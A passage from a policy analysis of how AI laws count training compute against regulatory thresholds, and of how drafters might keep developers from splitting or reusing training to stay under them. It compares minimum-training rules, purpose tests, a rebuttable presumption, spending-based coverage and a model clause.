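It is just as unclear whether Inflection-2.5, from the start-up Inflection AI, reaches the EU's threshold. The company said that the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that the company had reported at that level. Whether it reaches the threshold depends on what each figure includes.

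Public estimates of compute can't identify the developers that a clause has brought in. If later training takes 20% of the total, counting it multiplies the compute by 1.25, which is much less than the usual error in an estimate based on test scores. A regulator with the developers' records could identify them, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's guidelines requires developers to publish a breakdown of their compute.

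The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it may not help in counting the models these clauses add, since names alone would not show which models crossed 10^25 FLOP only because of synthetic data or reused weights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both have models well above 10^25, so the Act would cover them under any reasonable counting rule.

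It is equally hard to tell whether anyone has kept a model below a threshold to avoid the law. Pistillo and Villalobos's examples of model reuse and distillation show that the techniques work, but not that anyone used them for this purpose. Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had no evidence of developers hiding compute by joining models together.

If evasion were common, there should be unusually many models just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Epoch's list has no obvious gap. Six of its 33 models have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, including models from Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. This is only weak evidence against evasion, because the estimates are imprecise. All six models also came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so their developers had much less reason to avoid the threshold than they would today.

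Using less compute isn't by itself a sign of evasion either. Llama 3 70B was below 10^25, but Meta trained a much larger model in the same family, so it wasn't trying to stay out of the top tier. The shortage of chips and the lower cost of later training offer a commercial explanation for GPT-5's smaller pre-training run. OpenAI also released the model before SB 53 took effect.

Nvidia left clear evidence of avoidance with the A800, since it reduced only the link speed that the export rule measured. A developer that shortens a training run leaves no comparable evidence, since it may have run out of money, data or chips. To prove that the developer was avoiding a threshold, an investigator would probably need internal messages like the one in the Edwards merger case.

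## Drafting that closes evasion routes without widening coverage

A counting rule that ignores motive is easy to enforce, but it can cover people who haven't evaded anything. Drafters can narrow it by requiring a minimum amount of added training, or by counting only the compute a developer paid for. They can also add a purpose test, list the activities that count, or let a developer argue that the law shouldn't cover its model.

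### A minimum amount of added training

The minimums proposed or adopted so far are 15% of the base model's compute, one third of it, and a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. Any of these would exempt almost everyone who fine-tunes an open model while still covering a developer that retrains one at large scale. They would also cover a few developers who use a lot of compute on a harmless change, such as teaching a model to write in 30 more languages.

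A percentage minimum needs an aggregation rule of its own. Suppose the minimum is one third and each round of training is measured separately. A developer could start from a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and add 30% five times:

3 × 10^25 × 1.3^5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26.

The model has crossed the American threshold, but no single round reached one third. The rule therefore has to add the rounds together.

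A percentage threshold also depends on the base model's compute, which its developer may keep secret. A fixed threshold is easier to administer because a modifier needs only its own records. But as base models grow, a fixed threshold gradually starts to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

### Counting only what a developer spent or commissioned

Another design counts only the training that a developer carried out or paid for. The developer then cannot lower its total by hiring a contractor or splitting a run across a dozen cloud accounts. It also cannot publish its own base model, build on the weights, and leave the original training out of the count, because it paid for that training too. Regulators can check most of this from invoices and cloud bills.

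Commissioned models are hard to distinguish from purchased ones. Suppose a start-up spends about $87.5 million training a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. A larger company that ordered the model in advance would have commissioned the training, but one that bought the exclusive rights a month after training would not, even though it ends up with the same model. Drafters could close this gap by also counting the training behind any model to which a developer buys exclusive rights.

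This design can put duties on a client with little expertise, such as a ministry that orders a national-language model from a contractor. It also fails to cover two companies that each pay for half of a shared run.

### A purpose test

A third option is to add together separate rounds of training, by one company or several, only where avoiding the threshold was a main aim. As in merger law, officials should also have to show that the combined total exceeds the threshold. A developer that trains one model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would then not be covered, even if it said openly that it stopped there to avoid the law, because there would be no other training to add.

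The words "a main aim" set a middle standard. If avoidance had to be the only aim, any engineering reason would defeat the test, but if it only had to be one aim among many, a single email from a lawyer might be enough to bring a company under the law. The middle standard still leaves hard cases, such as when engineers train a model in two stages because better data arrived late, and their managers also welcome the lower compute count.

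A purpose test can cover evasion methods that drafters didn't foresee, but applying it takes a lot of work. Officials need internal messages, training plans and interviews, and developers may learn not to put their intentions in writing. Purpose tests worked tolerably in merger law but badly for bank deposits.

The table compares the designs at a threshold of 10^26 operations. The light fine-tuner adds 10^22 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. In the other cases, training uses 7 × 10^25 operations at first and another 4 × 10^25 later, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

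| Rule | Light fine-tuner | One company, ordinary reasons | Two companies with no contact | Two companies that agreed to split the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | Covered | Covered | Second company covered | Second company covered |
| Count added training only above one third of the base | Not covered | Covered | Second company covered | Second company covered |
| Count only own or commissioned training | Not covered | Covered | Neither covered | Neither covered, unless one paid for the other's work |
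| Purpose test alone | Not covered | Not covered | Neither covered | Both covered, if officials can prove the aim |

### Closed lists and inclusion by default

Drafters also have to decide which activities count. A closed list is the easiest to administer, because a developer can read it before training and keep only the records it needs. But a developer can evade the list by moving compute into an unlisted activity, such as generating training data. Inclusion by default, the European Commission's approach, prevents this. However, it also covers developers who use an unusual technique for ordinary reasons, and they have to log any work that might count.

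*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists questions that any counting rule would have to answer, including one about crashes. Large training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy. If a run needs 9.7 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula and the developer has to repeat 4% of the work, the chips perform about 1.01 × 10^26. A count based on hardware records would put the run over the American threshold, even though the repeated work adds nothing to the model.

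Another problem concerns models that keep learning while people use them. The model with 100 billion parameters described earlier had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it learned from a trillion tokens of user conversations a month, it would use another 6 × 10^23 FLOP monthly and cross the EU's threshold in less than two months. A closed list limited to training before release would exclude this additional compute.

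Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens when AI models do the research. The European Commission's compute count excludes experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, that exclusion may no longer apply, and a developer's exploratory research could be counted. This could greatly increase the total, since final training runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The Commission could prevent this by rewording the exclusion.

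One compromise is a closed list that a regulator can extend, where additions apply only to training that starts after a notice period. A developer might use a new loophole once, but it would know the rules for each run before paying for it.

### The EU's rebuttable presumption

A presumption lets a law count compute broadly and correct some of the mistakes afterwards. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

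The provider bears the burden of proof. It has to submit benchmark results, or forecasts if it hasn't finished training, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then judges whether the arguments are substantial enough to be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, comparing the model with the best ones at the time of notification. Before rejecting the arguments, it must give the provider a draft decision, access to the file and a chance to respond.

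This could help the developer of the merged model described earlier, which counted as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP because two weaker models went into it. The developer would have a good case if the merged model scored well below the leading models. A company that becomes a provider by heavily retraining a top-tier model can apparently use the same procedure, since its status as a provider also rests on a presumption.

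A provider cannot leave the top tier on the basis of safeguards it has added or plans to add. The tier exists to make providers assess risks and maintain safeguards, and a provider that left by promising safeguards would no longer have to keep them working. The European Commission reasons that a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to manage. The provider can use the same safeguards to meet its top-tier duties.

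Those duties continue while the Commission decides because the model's status begins when it meets the legal condition, even if no official has confirmed it yet. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from when the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. If the duties were paused during the review, a developer could release a powerful model, file a weak argument and delay the safety work for months.

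The guidelines set no deadline for a decision, which is hard on a small developer with a good case. Since providers must estimate their compute before the main training run, the best remedy is to submit forecasts early and hope for an answer before the duties become expensive. An acceptance isn't final, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines also describe no way to end the duties for a model that was among the best when its provider notified the Commission but later fell behind. By contrast, a provider whose model the Commission designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months.

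The procedure requires expert staff. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 32 more models would cross the threshold in 2026. If a quarter of their providers objected, the Commission would have to settle about eight technical disputes in a year. The procedure also does nothing about capable models below the threshold.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting problems by regulating companies. In their sample text, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

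How a company divides its training then makes little difference, because the costs of training in two stages, merging models, or training student models from a teacher all appear in the same research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They think its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. A spending test would have covered OpenAI however little compute that model used.

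The law would also no longer need to define what counts as a new model. California requires a report for each new frontier model, so someone has to decide when an update is large enough to count as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of their models, with an extra report when they make a particularly risky decision. A company-wide law could also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

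A company could still divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They also expect attempts to do this to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Their definition of spending is narrower than the federal FRONTIER Act's because it counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a retailer's spending on forecasting software wouldn't make its small AI laboratory a large developer.

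#### Small but capable developers

The main objection to a spending test is that it misses small developers with dangerous models. At the price used earlier, a laboratory could train two models with 10^26 operations each for $250 million in total. Even if it spent another $750 million on staff and experiments, it would only just reach $1 billion, and a laboratory that spent less would not be covered.

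Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. Their approach therefore works best for supervising a few large companies, and much less well as the only safeguard against a cheap model that could help someone make a weapon.

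The choice of financial test also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, calls this the "Ilya loophole", because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without any duties. The July text of the FRONTIER Act removed the revenue test from the basic tier. But a developer still counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from the audits and the safety framework.

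A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that training one model above 10^26 operations could bring the whole company under the law. The company would then have to settle the count only for its largest model. They consider this a sensible intermediate step. However, a developer whose largest model is near the threshold would still face the same questions about what to count.

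### Thresholds that can only rise

The July text of the US House bill tries another way to prevent wider coverage. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes this limit and questions whether the office would have enough resources.

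The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to raise them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. This protects small developers from an official who wants to regulate more of them by lowering the thresholds.

However, the bill also requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it lets more developers reach 10^26 operations, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which the official could not do, because they make models below the threshold more capable. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 after two years, and algorithms had become about six times as efficient, a model just below the new threshold could match one trained with 6 × 10^27 operations using the original algorithms. That is about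 60 times the original threshold.

Each increase would also narrow the bill's emergency powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not suspend a model that fell below a raised threshold, because it would no longer be a frontier model. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill wouldn't override stronger state laws, so a state could keep a lower threshold.

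The limit on lowering the threshold doesn't change how developers count their compute. If a court read the bill broadly, a company that lightly fine-tuned an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would count as a frontier developer. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt it. But if training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has in the past, a similar open model would reach the new threshold in 12 to 14 months, and the company would be covered again if it fine-tuned that model.

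The official could even widen coverage without changing the threshold. The bill counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", and the official must write the criteria for what is substantial. Loose criteria could add compute to a developer's total. A better limit on the official's power would apply to the counting rules as well as the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it, and a power to lower it by a limited amount would keep some protection for small developers. But if the official could at most halve the threshold at each two-year review, it would still fall behind a sixfold improvement in methods.

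### A model clause

A clause that combines several of these designs, for a threshold of 10^26 operations, might read:

1. A developer counts all the training it has done on a model, including the training of any earlier model whose weights it reused. Training that it paid for, or that a company under common control did, counts as its own.
2. A developer counts an unrelated company's training only if it adds more than 10^25 operations of its own to that company's model.
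3. If companies agree to divide the training of a model, and a main aim is to keep any of them below the threshold, each one counts the whole.
4. A developer that this law covers only because of rule 2 may show that its model is no more capable than the one it started from. The regulator must decide within 60 days, and the developer's duties continue until then.

The light fine-tuner adds 10^22 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. This is a thousandth of the minimum in rule 2, so the company doesn't count the original training compute and has no duties. It doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train the base model or explain why it chose that model.

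In the split run, one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. If they belong to the same group, rule 1 combines the two amounts into a total of 1.1 × 10^26, and officials don't have to prove intent. If they are unrelated, rule 2 covers the second company, again without proof of intent, but covering the first company as well requires rule 3 and evidence of an agreement. Covering the first company matters if the second is a shell company with no staff or money.

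Rule 4 is for a developer that adds a lot of training to an open model without making it more capable. The regulator can test the original and modified models side by side, which is easier than the comparison with a hypothetical model that SB 1047's early performance clause required. But a developer trying to avoid coverage has a reason to test its own model badly, so the regulator would need to run some of the tests itself.

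#### Where the clause still fails

A group could divide the same run among 12 unrelated companies. Each would use about 9.2 × 10^24 operations, just under the minimum in rule 2, and officials would have to prove both an agreement and its aim. Without an agreement, the clause would cover nobody. For example, ten independent developers could each add 9 × 10^24 operations to an open model that began at 9 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.8 × 10^26 without making any of them a frontier developer.

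The fixed minimum will also become too low as models grow. Once open models reach 10^27 operations, a company could exceed the minimum by adding just over 1% to a model's training compute. Rule 4 would help only if the addition didn't improve the model. Lawmakers could use a percentage instead, but then companies that modify models would again depend on figures that other companies keep secret.

The clause largely misses distillation, because a company that trains a small model on a rival's outputs reuses no weights and so counts only its own training compute. The clause also doesn't cover someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing an open model's safeguards. A law would have to address that separately.

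The clause does not cover better training methods. A developer that needs only 5 × 10^25 operations to match an older model trained with 10^26 has not split or borrowed any compute, so none of the four rules would apply.
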